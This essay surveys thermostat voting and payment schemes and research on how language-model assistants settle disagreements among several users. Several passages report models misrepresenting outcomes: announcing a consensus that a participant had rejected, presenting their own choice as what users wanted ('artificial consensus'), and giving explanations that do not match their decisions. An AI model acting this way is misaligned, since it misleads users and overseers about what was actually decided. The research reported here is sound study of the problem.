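*Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (Zhang, Lam and Wang, 2014) applied Moulin's result to room temperature. It criticised earlier systems, including Thermovote's averages and a comfort model that Lam and Wang had helped to design, because false votes could distort both. In its example, three people want 23, 25 and 26 °C. The first person can lower the average from 24.7 °C to 24 °C by claiming to want 21 °C, while the median stays at 25 °C.

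Occupants usually report how warm they feel, so the controller has to turn votes into temperatures. Zhang and his co-authors propose two methods. The controller can estimate each person's ideal temperature from their votes and use the median, or it can take the median vote and convert it to a temperature with a general comfort model. Both are strategy-proof under the paper's assumptions, but the second guarantees only that a majority prefers the median vote, not the resulting temperature.

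The researchers then simulated groups of 10 to 100 people whose ideal temperatures were spread around 24.5 °C. In the case they describe, the best setting left 8% dissatisfied, compared with 18% for the median of the estimated ideals and 20% for the median vote. Both methods generally did better than a constant temperature, but the advantage shrank in larger groups and disappeared when the estimates were poor.

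Part of the gap between 8% and 18% comes from errors in estimating people's ideals, so not all of it results from encouraging honesty. The 8% must come from a fairly small group, because with ideals spread this widely, any setting would leave about a fifth of a very large group dissatisfied. The simulated occupants all voted honestly, so the simulation doesn't measure how much damage lying does under other rules.

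The median's larger drawback is that it ignores how strongly people feel. It stays at 22 °C even if the fifth worker is five times as sensitive as the others, whereas the utilitarian rule would then choose 26 °C. Moulin's other rules have the same limitation because people report only their ideal temperatures. Asking them how much each degree matters would bring back the problem of exaggeration, since anyone could claim to be extremely sensitive.

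### Making people pay for their influence

Economists have a way to discourage exaggeration when people can pay with money or something like it. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, people state how much each option would cost them, the group chooses the option with the lowest total, and anyone whose statement changed the result pays the cost that the change imposed on everyone else.

Suppose the office must choose between 22 and 26 °C for the day, and discomfort has a price of one point per degree. The fifth worker is five times as sensitive as the others:

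| Cost in points | 22 °C | 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 0 | 4 |
| Fifth worker | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

The room goes to 26 °C. Without the fifth worker, it would have been at 22 °C and the others would have had no discomfort. The fifth worker is therefore charged 16 points, which equals the discomfort that the change causes the others. This is still worthwhile for the fifth worker, who avoids 20 points of discomfort.

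Now suppose the fifth worker is no more sensitive than the others, so 22 °C really costs them only 4 points. They could still get 26 °C by claiming 20, but they would pay 16 points to avoid a cost of 4. Or suppose the fifth worker reports 20 and one of the other four exaggerates, claiming that 26 °C would cost them 10 points. The room would stay at 22 °C, but the worker who exaggerated would pay 8 points to save 4, because everyone else's reported costs total 20 at 22 °C and 12 at 26 °C. Honesty is the better choice in both cases. A worker's claim can change the setting, but the price they pay depends only on what the others report.

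The scheme is much weaker against groups. If two of the four each claim a loss of 13 points at 26 °C, the room stays at 22 °C. Neither pays anything, because each one's claim is enough to keep the room cool without the other's. The fifth worker loses the full 20 points and gets no compensation.

Payments in real money also create two fairness problems. People with less money will state a lower price for the same discomfort. A worker with a circulatory illness would pay every day for a temperature that an employer might have to provide free under disability law. Equal allowances of points avoid the first problem but not the second.

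### The smartSDH trial

In *smartSDH*, Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) tested a VCG scheme on the overhead lights of an open-plan university office in California. They believed this was the first use of VCG in a real building. The five-month trial had 27 participants. The paper calls them employees in one place and undergraduates in another, although half were aged 22 to 25 and the rest were older.

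Between 9 am and 5 pm, the participants could control the lights only through a website. They chose among three brightness levels (33%, 67% and 100%) and stated how many points, from 0 to 100, they would give up per hour to have their favourite instead of each of the other two. The software recalculated the best level for each lighting zone whenever someone logged on, logged off or changed their answer.

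The researchers couldn't charge volunteers for light, so they turned the payments into rewards. With n people logged on, each person earned points per hour equal to

100 × n − (the total cost that the other people stated)

With five people present, for example, the starting amount is 500. If the chosen level costs the others 60 points in total, a person earns 440. If it also costs that person 30, they are left with the equivalent of 410, which is 500 minus the whole group's cost of 90. So everyone is best off when the group's true total is as low as possible, and a false report can only raise it. The starting amount is large enough that, in theory, every participant does better than they would with the usual lighting and no points. The points counted towards catered lunches for the whole group and gave people a chance of winning gift cards in a lottery, which gave out $2,900 worth over the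 trial.

Satisfaction fell over time. Participants rated the lighting and the rewards from 1 to 5 in repeated surveys:

| | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–15 | Weeks 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the light | 3.44 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| Satisfied with the rewards | 3.57 | 3.16 | 3.24 |

Both declines were statistically significant. Before the trial, people had given the light an average rating of 4.39, so they seem to have been happier without the scheme. The lights used 35% less energy than they would have at full brightness, but any dimmer setting would have saved energy by that measure.

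Konstantakopoulos and colleagues offer several explanations. Some participants said they were too busy to keep reporting their preferences, and the novelty probably wore off. The researchers' budget limited the rewards, so 100 points may have been too little to make up for light that someone strongly disliked. The website also showed who else was present, which would have made it easier to coordinate answers.

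Distrust may have mattered as much as any of these. Some participants were pleased because they had always found the lights too bright, while others insisted that nobody could want them so dim and took a correct result for a mistake. The researchers add that it is more acceptable to walk into a full office and turn the lights up than to turn them down, so a scheme that dims the room goes against people's habits as well as their preferences.

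The result counts more against the scheme as the researchers ran it than against the mathematics. Under VCG, people should be better off when light and points are counted together, so lower satisfaction with the light alone would not contradict it. The fall in satisfaction with the rewards is harder to reconcile with the theory. But no comparison group voted without payments, so people may have tired of the voting itself. The researchers also had no way to check whether the payments achieved their purpose of making reports honest. To prevent one kind of cheating, the website checked participants' locations, since they could otherwise have earned points by voting from elsewhere or leaving a computer logged on.

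### Compensating the people who lose

Under ordinary VCG, the four colleagues who are too warm do not receive the fifth worker's 16 points. Many people would find it more natural for those who get their preferred temperature to compensate those who don't.

The obvious way to do this, sharing the discomfort equally, invites false claims. Suppose again that everyone is equally sensitive and the room is at 22 °C, which causes the fifth worker 4 points of discomfort. An equal share is 0.8 points, so the other four give 0.8 each and the fifth worker receives 3.2. If the fifth worker claims 15 points of discomfort instead, the room stays at 22 °C, because 26 °C would cause the others 16 in total. The others now give 3 points each, and the fifth worker receives 12 points for 4 points of discomfort.

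*Policy Design for Controlling Set-Point Temperature of ACs in Shared Spaces* (Tushar, Tao and colleagues, 2016) uses a more careful payment method, the Arrow–d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet (AGV) mechanism. It bases a person's payment on how their report is likely to affect other people, so claiming more discomfort doesn't automatically earn them more money. *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings* (2016) sets out the version for shared rooms, in which the payments cover the energy cost exactly and everyone can expect the same net benefit. AGV's guarantee of honesty is weaker than VCG's because it holds only on average and only if people expect others to be honest too.

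Tushar and colleagues tried the method in a small meeting room in Singapore, with 30 people in six groups of five. Every half hour, each person chose one of nine statements about cooling the room by a degree, leaving it alone or warming it by a degree. Each statement gave each of the three options a value between −$0.40 and $0.40. The researchers chose the option with the highest total value after energy costs, and calculated what each person would pay or receive.

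The groups started at 22 °C and settled at 24 °C. In one group, the total value members placed on the temperature rose from $0.20 to $0.80, and across all six groups the energy cost fell by about 9%. Much of this improvement probably came from warming a room that was too cold, which a simple vote might also have done. In another group, each member had an expected net benefit of $0.062, whereas the standard AGV payments would have given two people more than $0.10 and the other three less than $0.06. These calculations assume the participants reported truthfully, so the trial did not test whether the payments made anyone more honest.

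For everyday use, Tushar and colleagues suggest using virtual company money and giving people with high balances priority in booking rooms. If somebody doesn't vote, the system would use their past preferences, which is fairer to them than assuming they are comfortable, as Thermovote does. But this may be the wrong kind of compensation for a persistent minority. A worker who is cold at their desk all year would build up a large balance and get first choice of meeting rooms, but their desk would be no warmer.

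Gupta and Kar's *Human-in-the-loop Thermal Management for Smart Buildings* proposes a simpler-looking price for each unit of temperature change, to discourage people from misstating what they want. Its controller counts no discomfort within a person's tolerance range and, outside it, counts the square of the distance from the range. In the example office, this gives 23.7 °C, just above the range four of the workers accept. Without a price, the fifth worker could raise the room to 24.5 °C, the lowest temperature they accept, by reporting a lower limit of 28.5 °C.

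### Whether people abuse wider control

All these schemes assume that people will exaggerate if they benefit from it, but there is little evidence of how often they do in real buildings. Erickson and Cerpa suspected exaggeration in Thermovote but did not confirm it. A long study at the University of California, San Diego, sometimes reassures readers more than it should.

In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) gave 220 people in a computer science building a web-based thermostat and followed its use for 21 months. It let them change the temperature by 3 °F (1.7 °C) either way, while the wall thermostats were designed to allow only 1 °F. The researchers concluded that wider control did not lead to abuse. Settings made through Genie varied less than those made on the wall thermostats, some of which building staff had already adjusted to allow a much wider range. Zones with Genie used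 3.4% more energy overall, a difference that could be due to chance. In a final survey, people rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5 with Genie and 2.9 with the wall thermostats. One user set their office to 67 °F (19.4 °C) because heat gave them migraines, and said it had made a real difference to their work.

Most of these people had little reason to exaggerate, because the analysis covers offices with one occupant. The researchers left out conference rooms and kitchens, and had never given users control of public spaces because they expected conflicts. But some small offices shared a thermostat with neighbouring rooms. For these offices, Genie listed the other rooms affected, encouraged people to be considerate and left them to settle disagreements in person. That may have helped, but the study doesn't report separate results for the offices that shared a thermostat.

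Genie is therefore good evidence that people with their own office don't waste energy or choose extreme settings just because they can, but weak evidence about shared rooms, where one person's request affects someone else. The study does describe one shared office where two people who wanted different temperatures changed the thermostat several times a day.

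## What AI assistants do when their users disagree

Two colleagues who keep changing the same thermostat know that they disagree. If they instead sent their requests to an assistant built on a language model, the assistant would first have to detect that the requests came from two people who want different things. Developers have mostly trained such models on conversations with one person.

### One user in the training data

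A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, each labelled with its source. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, which has one label each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. When several people share an assistant, the software typically writes their names into the text and sends all their messages under the single user label. The model can read who asked for what, but the format doesn't mark the speakers as separate principals.

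Developers first train an AI assistant on example requests, each with one good answer. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores every answer by what an average user would like, so the model gets no practice in weighing one person's wishes against another's. Yang and colleagues suggest that when users disagree, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often.

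*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes how assistants have gained memory, tools and the ability to act for people, while many are still organised around one user. Treating a household as one person does little harm when the assistant only answers questions, but it matters more once the assistant controls the heating.

People with unusual preferences can lose out even when they use an assistant alone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on feedback from a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The model learns to be direct, which suits the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on length, tone and level of detail gets an answer that is wrong for them on all three.

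*When to Ask a Question* (2026) shows why an assistant might not ask people what they want, even though asking would help. In its mathematical model, an assistant plans a trip without knowing whether the user belongs to a large group or a smaller one that cares more about cost. Each question takes up the user's time, and the answers are not fully reliable. If the smaller group is small enough, the policy with the best average result is to ask nothing and assume everyone belongs to the larger group. This policy applies the utilitarian rule across users and leaves the minority with almost no chance of a suitable plan.

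Personal settings could solve both of these problems, but not a dispute over one thermostat.

### What home assistants and building controls do now

Household assistants tell people apart. According to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, Alexa+, Amazon's assistant built on language models, recognises individual users and keeps track of their preferences in food, music and films. Amazon says tens of millions of customers use Alexa+ and that a subscriber's whole household can share it. Alexa+ doesn't let people switch between accounts, so Amazon recommends that every adult in a family upgrade their own. A household can also register all its devices under one primary account and create a profile for each member.

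Google's speakers recognise people by voice and play music from the default service of whoever asks, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. A guest gets the service of whoever set up Voice Match first. Other choices apply to everyone in the home. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once a home switches to the company's new assistant, everyone there has to use it and hear the same voice, and the home can't switch back. Household managers decide whether guests and children may search the camera history.

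These features determine whose account to use and what each person may do, but not what happens when two adults with equal rights ask for different temperatures. Neither company's guides to the features give a rule for this. The thermostat presumably follows the latest command. Google is still working on the more basic task of understanding a household. In May 2026, Android Authority reported on updates meant to help Gemini for Home understand phrases such as "the nanny" or "my wife's car".

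Research prototypes have more explicit rules. In *S5-SHB Agent* (2026), several software agents with different jobs can send commands to the same device. The safety agent's commands always override conflicting ones. A language model resolves other conflicts, and if it fails, the system compares the agents' past performance. This resembles a protected limit with discretion allowed within it, although the conflicts are between software agents rather than people.

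In *SHACR* (2026), a model explains why two automation rules in a home clash and suggests a repair, but the software can't apply the repair until a user approves it. In a shared home, the outcome may depend on which user gets to approve.

*MAP* (2025) includes two test scenarios with rules written into the prompt. In one, roommates have agreed on 70 °F (21 °C) as the normal temperature. In the other, a care robot must serve residents in alphabetical order whenever their schedules or preferences conflict. Alphabetical order is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but a resident called Zoe would be a persistent minority, losing nearly every time because of her name.

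Language models do not yet seem to run many building controls. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026. Four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a working building. The reviewers judged three of the 66 applications close to practical use and the rest suitable only for research. They see better prospects for models that help staff find information or tidy up sensor names than for models that control equipment on their own. Companies may be using systems they haven't described in journals, so the review is better evidence about research than about the market.

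*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada et al., 2025) describes a generative model that set temperatures in a real office, using sensor readings, past data and occupants' reports of how comfortable they felt. If one occupant reports "too cold" and four report "fine", the model has to weigh those reports to choose a single temperature. Unless the prompt gives a rule for this, the weighing happens inside the model, where neither the occupants nor the manager can inspect it.

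### Who gets to choose the rule

In August 2026, Du published an audit of what language models do when different aggregation rules lead to different choices. Du distinguishes whether a model can apply a rule correctly from who has the authority to pick the rule, which Du calls aggregation-rule authority.

Each test gave a model two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. Du used two sets of 1,000 cases. In the first, the ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 10. In the second, they came from pairs of people who had rated the same five films on the website MovieLens. In 600 cases in each set, the utilitarian choice (the highest total rating) differed from the maximin choice (the highest minimum rating). The other 400 were controls. In 200 of these, both people had the same favourite, and in the other 200, their favourites differed but the two rules gave the same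 choice.

Du gave each of 2,000 cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with three different prompts, which produced 18,000 responses. In the first prompt, the user asked for a recommendation and didn't mention how to combine the ratings. In the second, the user kept that decision and told the model to ask when reasonable methods led to different results. In the third, the user let the model choose a reasonable method and asked for a brief explanation of it.

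The paper prints one case in full, which includes the two options from the earlier example (rated 1 and 9, and 4 and 4). The two people appear as "You" and "Other":

| Option | You | Other | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | **10** | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Option C is best under the utilitarian rule, while D is best under the maximin rule and the Nash product (by 16 to 9). When nobody said who should choose the method, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended C because it had the highest total. When the user kept the decision, the model explained that one method led to C and the other to D, and asked which the user wanted. When the user delegated the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol again recommended C and Qwen also chose C, but Claude chose D.

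The full results follow this pattern. The table shows how often each model committed to one option in the 1,200 cases where the two rules disagreed:

| Who chooses the method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody said | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The user | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.08% is a single response. In nearly all the others, the models explained how different methods led to different options and asked the user to decide. They weren't simply refusing to help, since under the same instruction, when both people had the same favourite, GPT still committed to one option in 100% of cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%.

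The models behaved less consistently when people had different favourites but the two rules agreed. In those cases, GPT committed to an option only 1.0% of the time, Qwen 20.3% and Claude 65.3%. Asking was not necessarily a mistake, since a third rule might have led to a different option, but an assistant that asked so often could become tiresome in daily use.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when people's stated preferences don't determine an action. It warns that a model may then present its own choice as what users wanted, creating an "artificial consensus". Du's results suggest that one instruction can prevent much of this in simple cases. Without it, the models usually picked an option and never told the user that a different method would have produced a different choice.

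### What the models chose when left to decide

Delegating the decision didn't make the outcome predictable. These are the shares of committed answers that matched the utilitarian choice:

| Ratings and prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, nobody said | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random, model chooses | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films, nobody said | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
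| Films, model chooses | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Almost all the other answers matched the maximin choice. GPT almost always chose the highest total with random numbers, but only about half the time with film ratings. With delegation, Claude and Qwen chose the highest total more often in both sets, while GPT chose it less often in one and barely changed in the other. The delegation prompt also asked for an explanation, which may account for part of the change.

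These differences aren't due to an inability to calculate. When Du named a rule and told the models to apply it, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials (250 cases, two rules and three models). But matching a rule's answer doesn't prove that a model followed the rule.

Du also gave the models an identical prompt twice. GPT changed its choice in 8.0% of cases, Qwen in 10.0% and Claude in 20.4%. When Du presented the same numbers as a choice of restaurant or trip, each model changed its choice in between 14 and 24% of cases. The result can therefore depend on chance when two people disagree, or on how one of them words the request. A fair lottery has some merit, as Diamond argued against Harsanyi, but here nobody has set the odds or told the users that there is a lottery.

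The assistant could ask how to settle the disagreement, but if it asks only the person at the keyboard, that person can choose the outcome by choosing the rule. Du's prompts tell the model to consult "the user", who in the printed case is one of the two people whose wishes conflict. This person, "you", rated D at 4 and C at only 1, and so has good reason to say that the lowest rating should count most. The other person gave C a 9 and would prefer to add the ratings. Du's audit doesn't test whether a model would notice this problem and ask both people.

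The tests are also simpler than most real disputes. Both people's wishes are given as exact numbers on a scale that everyone is assumed to use the same way, and the conversation ends after one answer. Du adds that the figures describe these models with these prompts and might not hold after an update.

### Following an order of authority

Some organisations rank people instead of choosing a rule for aggregating their preferences. Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests for assistants with several users, to see whether models can respect such a ranking. They first released it in April 2026, and the updated version covers 26 models.

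They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action a with the highest weighted total

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user i and wᵢ is that user's priority. Some actions are off limits, such as revealing private information to someone with no right to it. The model doesn't have to work out the weights or the limits, because the test supplies them.

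In the first task, each user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and a higher level wins in a conflict. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new product while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model has to decide which requests to accept and then carry them out exactly, including details such as a word limit. Accuracy in carrying out requests was lower when they conflicted:

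| Model | Compatible requests | Conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Conflict may not account for the whole drop. The researchers gave four older models the top-ranked users' requests from the conflict cases, each one alone. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, so the other users' requests had been lowering it. Accuracy didn't improve for GPT-5.2, and it fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For those two models, the conflict cases may have contained harder instructions.

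Job titles can also interfere with the stated order of authority. In another test, the researchers gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. An assistant with that tendency might give extra weight to a manager's preferred room temperature even if the office had agreed to count everyone's wishes equally.

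Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. The model had to collect several people's availability and find a time that suited everyone whose attendance was required, so any of those people could in effect veto a time. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding 80.1% of the time. When models failed, they either reached no agreement or proposed a time that someone had ruled out or never confirmed. Llama-3-70B once announced a consensus even though a participant had clearly stated a conflict.

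Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. When one organiser answered for everybody from the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points for the four models tested. The absolute scores are less reliable because another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

A third task tested whether models keep one person's information from another. This would matter to a worker who asks for a warmer room because of an illness and doesn't want colleagues to know about it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on serving people who were entitled to the information. An assistant could fail the worker by revealing the illness or by being too cautious to act on it.

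Muses-Bench measures obedience to an order of authority, so a model could score perfectly without being able to treat equals fairly. In the example office, all five workers have equal standing, and a model that had mastered the benchmark would still have no rule for setting the temperature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test explicit policies, "not general preference aggregation". They also warn that a ranking based on seniority could reinforce existing inequalities of power, and think users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

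### Language models as group recommenders

A model could instead look at the group and pick a rule to suit it. Waterschoot and colleagues tested this in the restaurant study, in which outsiders judged recommendations for imaginary groups of five. For each group, six rules each produced a recommendation. A language model predicted five times how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find each one, then chose the recommendation with the best average.

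Before training, one version of Llama gave proposals an average fairness rating of 1.82 on a scale from −3 to 3, while people's ratings averaged 0.55. The model's ratings also barely varied, so an assistant that relied on it would have rated almost any decision as fair. The researchers therefore trained two models on ratings from the earlier study of 288 people, along with written reasons generated by a larger model, and used the one whose answers were closer to people's.

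In the new study, the restaurants chosen this way scored 0.82 for fairness, 0.68 for members' satisfaction and 0.81 for agreement. The fairness and agreement scores were the study's highest, but the method had no statistically significant overall effect on perceived fairness.

Four of the 16 groups had one member whose tastes differed from everyone else's, much like the example office. The model chose adding the ratings for two of these groups and taking turns for the other two. It never chose majority voting or least misery. Participants expected members of these groups to be significantly more satisfied with the model's choices than with those of majority voting, and more likely to agree on them.

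That is evidence against simple majority voting when one person's preferences differ from the rest of the group's. It is much weaker evidence that a group needs a language model, because Waterschoot and colleagues don't report that the model did better than adding or taking turns in these groups.

The perfect score in Du's study for applying named rules might not hold for larger groups either. According to Du, earlier work by Waterschoot and colleagues found that models' accuracy in applying a rule depended on how complex the group was and how the prompt presented its preferences. Another of their studies found that when models chose freely, the reasons they gave did not always match the recommendation. A member who asks why they lost could therefore get an explanation that has little to do with the actual decision.

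### Language models as mediators

Mediation might serve minorities better than a formula, because people can explain why something matters to them. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uchoa and colleagues compared mediation by a language model with a numerical rule for combining preferences. They found that mediation could favour marginalised groups, while the rule tended to maximise overall benefit. If this holds up, a mediator might give weight to the fifth worker's illness, which a vote count leaves out.

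But the comparison included only one numerical rule, and Forster and colleagues point out that different voting rules give very different results. A maximin rule or a proportional veto might have protected the same groups. The preferences also came from invented students, parents and institutions, so no real person accepted or rejected a settlement.

When language-model agents negotiate on behalf of different people, agents that speak first or argue more fluently can gain an advantage. Forster and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to make the decision and a language model to explain it, so that people could check how much influence each of them had. They have not yet tested this combination.

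Other research on group discussion gives less reason to expect models to favour minorities. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each question and asked participants whether they thought their view was a minority one. They then had language models summarise the opinions. On the two questions where the researchers compared minority opinions with the rest, every model represented the minority opinions less well. A mediator that began with such a summary would be missing part of the minority's case.

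*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment in which 281 groups chose among several options, one of which was best. With a language model guiding the discussion, 23% of groups chose the best option, compared with 30% with a human facilitator and 31% with no facilitator. These differences could be due to chance. The task tests whether people pool what they know, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts of preference, but they show that adding a model to a discussion doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

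*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* considers whether a model that helps people find common ground could give them more equal influence. Unlike a thermostat setting, a written statement can record a reservation or leave out a disputed point.

### The missing test of four against one

Du's audit can't show how a model treats a minority, because each group had only two people. If one worker wants 22 °C and another wants 26 °C, adding up their discomfort favours neither, but with four against one it favours the four. Preferring the highest total often meant siding with whoever gave the more extreme ratings in Du's cases, whereas in the office it would mean siding with the majority. A model might well treat those two situations differently.

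No published study appears to have tested how a general-purpose assistant decides when several people disagree with one or two others, a single outcome binds them all, and the prompt gives no rule for choosing it. The restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues comes closest, but its model had special training and a fixed list of rules to choose from.

A researcher could easily test this by extending Du's prompts to groups of five, varying the size of the minority and how strongly its members feel, and counting how often each model follows the majority. Repeating the decision over many simulated days would also show whether a model's decisions change when the same person keeps losing.

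## Which lessons from room control apply to AI assistants

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on four-against-one conflicts comes from rooms. It applies to an assistant only where the assistant's decisions resemble a thermostat's. The rules for room temperature rely on five premises:

- One outcome binds everyone.
- The options lie on one ordered scale.
- The harms are mild, reversible and roughly comparable.
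- The people affected are known and present.
- Each decision is one of many.

Even a thermostat can fail one of these, for instance when the cold makes somebody ill. Other decisions fail more of them:

| | Lights and music in a shared flat | A meeting time | Recording a guest | A carer and a patient who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome for all | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the microphone picks up the whole room | Often |
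| One ordered scale | Brightness and volume, but not style | Only in part | No, only yes or no | Sometimes |
| Mild, comparable harms | Usually | Usually | No | Often not |
| Known and present | Flatmates, but not neighbours | Not always | The guest may be a stranger | Usually |
| One of many | Yes | If the meeting is regular | Often not | Yes, but the stakes vary |

If people don't have to share an outcome, an assistant has no reason to average their wishes. One flatmate can listen through headphones, and an assistant that writes recipes can give a vegetarian and a meat-eater separate recipes. But separate options aren't always equal. A colleague who can't make the chosen meeting time can read the minutes but has no say in the decisions.

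### Options without a middle

The median resists exaggeration only if preferences are single-peaked, and preferences about meeting times may not be. Suppose three colleagues need to meet for an hour. One wants 9 am, another wants noon, and the third wants 4 pm. The third could also manage 9 am but has to collect a child at noon. The median of their honest answers is noon, the third colleague's worst time. By claiming to want 9 am, the third colleague moves the median to 9 am.

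A second scale causes trouble even when everyone's wishes are simple. Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, share a living room where an assistant sets the brightness and the music volume, each from 0 to 10. Ana wants brightness 2 and volume 8, Ben wants 5 and 2, and Cleo wants 8 and 5. The table shows how far three settings are from each person's ideal, measured in a straight line:

| Brightness and volume | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
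|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6.5 and 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 6.5 and 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Taking the median of each scale gives 5 and 5. Ben and Cleo prefer 6.5 and 3.5 to that, Ana and Cleo prefer 6.5 and 5.5 to 6.5 and 3.5, and Ana and Ben prefer 5 and 5 to 6.5 and 5.5. Each of the three settings therefore loses a majority vote to another. No one person can improve on the median by lying, but Ben and Cleo can get 6.5 and 3.5 if they both name it as their ideal. With a single scale, no group can gain in this way. If Ana wants loud music only when the lights are low, even one person may be able to gain by lying.

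Musical styles have no order at all, so there is no median to take. With three or more styles to choose from, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves no strategy-proof rule except letting one person decide. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. With three or more options, no such rule can meet four conditions together:

- It works for any set of rankings.
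- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this to training AI models. A reward model fitted to several people's comparisons combines their preferences, so it must violate one of the conditions, and developers usually don't state which.

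These theorems show that no rule is perfect, but they don't show how often people would gain by lying in practice. Arrow's result also covers only rules based on rankings. A controller that adds up discomfort avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences, but it then has to compare one person's discomfort with another's, and people can still exaggerate.

An assistant that writes its own list of options also influences the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that ordinary training on human feedback behaves like a Borda count, which makes it sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Suppose three of five flatmates prefer jazz to techno. Under a Borda count, jazz wins by 3 to 2. If the assistant then adds a second techno playlist, which everyone ranks just below the first, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. The original techno playlist now beats jazz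 by 7 points to 6, although nobody's taste has changed.

### When discomfort is the wrong measure

A majority vote is the wrong way to decide whether to record a guest, even though people have no reason to lie when there are only two options. Suppose four hosts want an assistant to record a conversation so that it can write notes, and each values the notes at 3 points. The guest objects and would lose 10 points. Adding up the points favours recording, by 12 to 10.

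A guest who refuses to be recorded is claiming control over what happens to their own voice, so it is a mistake to treat the refusal as a large amount of discomfort. Deleting the file later can't remove copies somebody has already made. A veto suits this case better than it suits room control, because leaving the recorder off is always a harmless fallback. The guest may not know that a device is listening, so the assistant can't read silence as consent.

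A veto can still conflict with another serious claim. If one of the hosts is hard of hearing and needs a live transcript, switching everything off would exclude them. If the guest agrees, the assistant could provide captions and delete them immediately.

A carer and a patient may disagree about the heating for reasons that can't be inferred from the temperatures they request. According to *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a household's setpoint can express care, hospitality or frugality as well as a wish for warmth. A carer who asks for 21 °C may be worried about the patient's lungs, while the patient who asks for 17 °C may be worried about the bill. A compromise of 19 °C might not address either worry. The comfort standards don't determine whose preference should govern a shared home, according to the paper.

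The assistant has to identify who is entitled to decide before it weighs anyone's comfort. A patient who understands the risk should normally make the choice. Otherwise, the choice passes to whoever has the legal authority to decide for the patient, and that person may not be the carer.

### Decisions that last

Taking turns works for a weekly meeting but not for a decision that people make once and live with for years. They may then disagree about timing even if they want the same things. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give the example of two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year. In the year they expand the hotel, each would lose $1 million instead, and afterwards each would earn $6 million a year. Alice values a dollar next year at two-thirds of a dollar today, and Bob values it at one-third. Their formula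 gives these present values, in millions of dollars:

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | **14.1** |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

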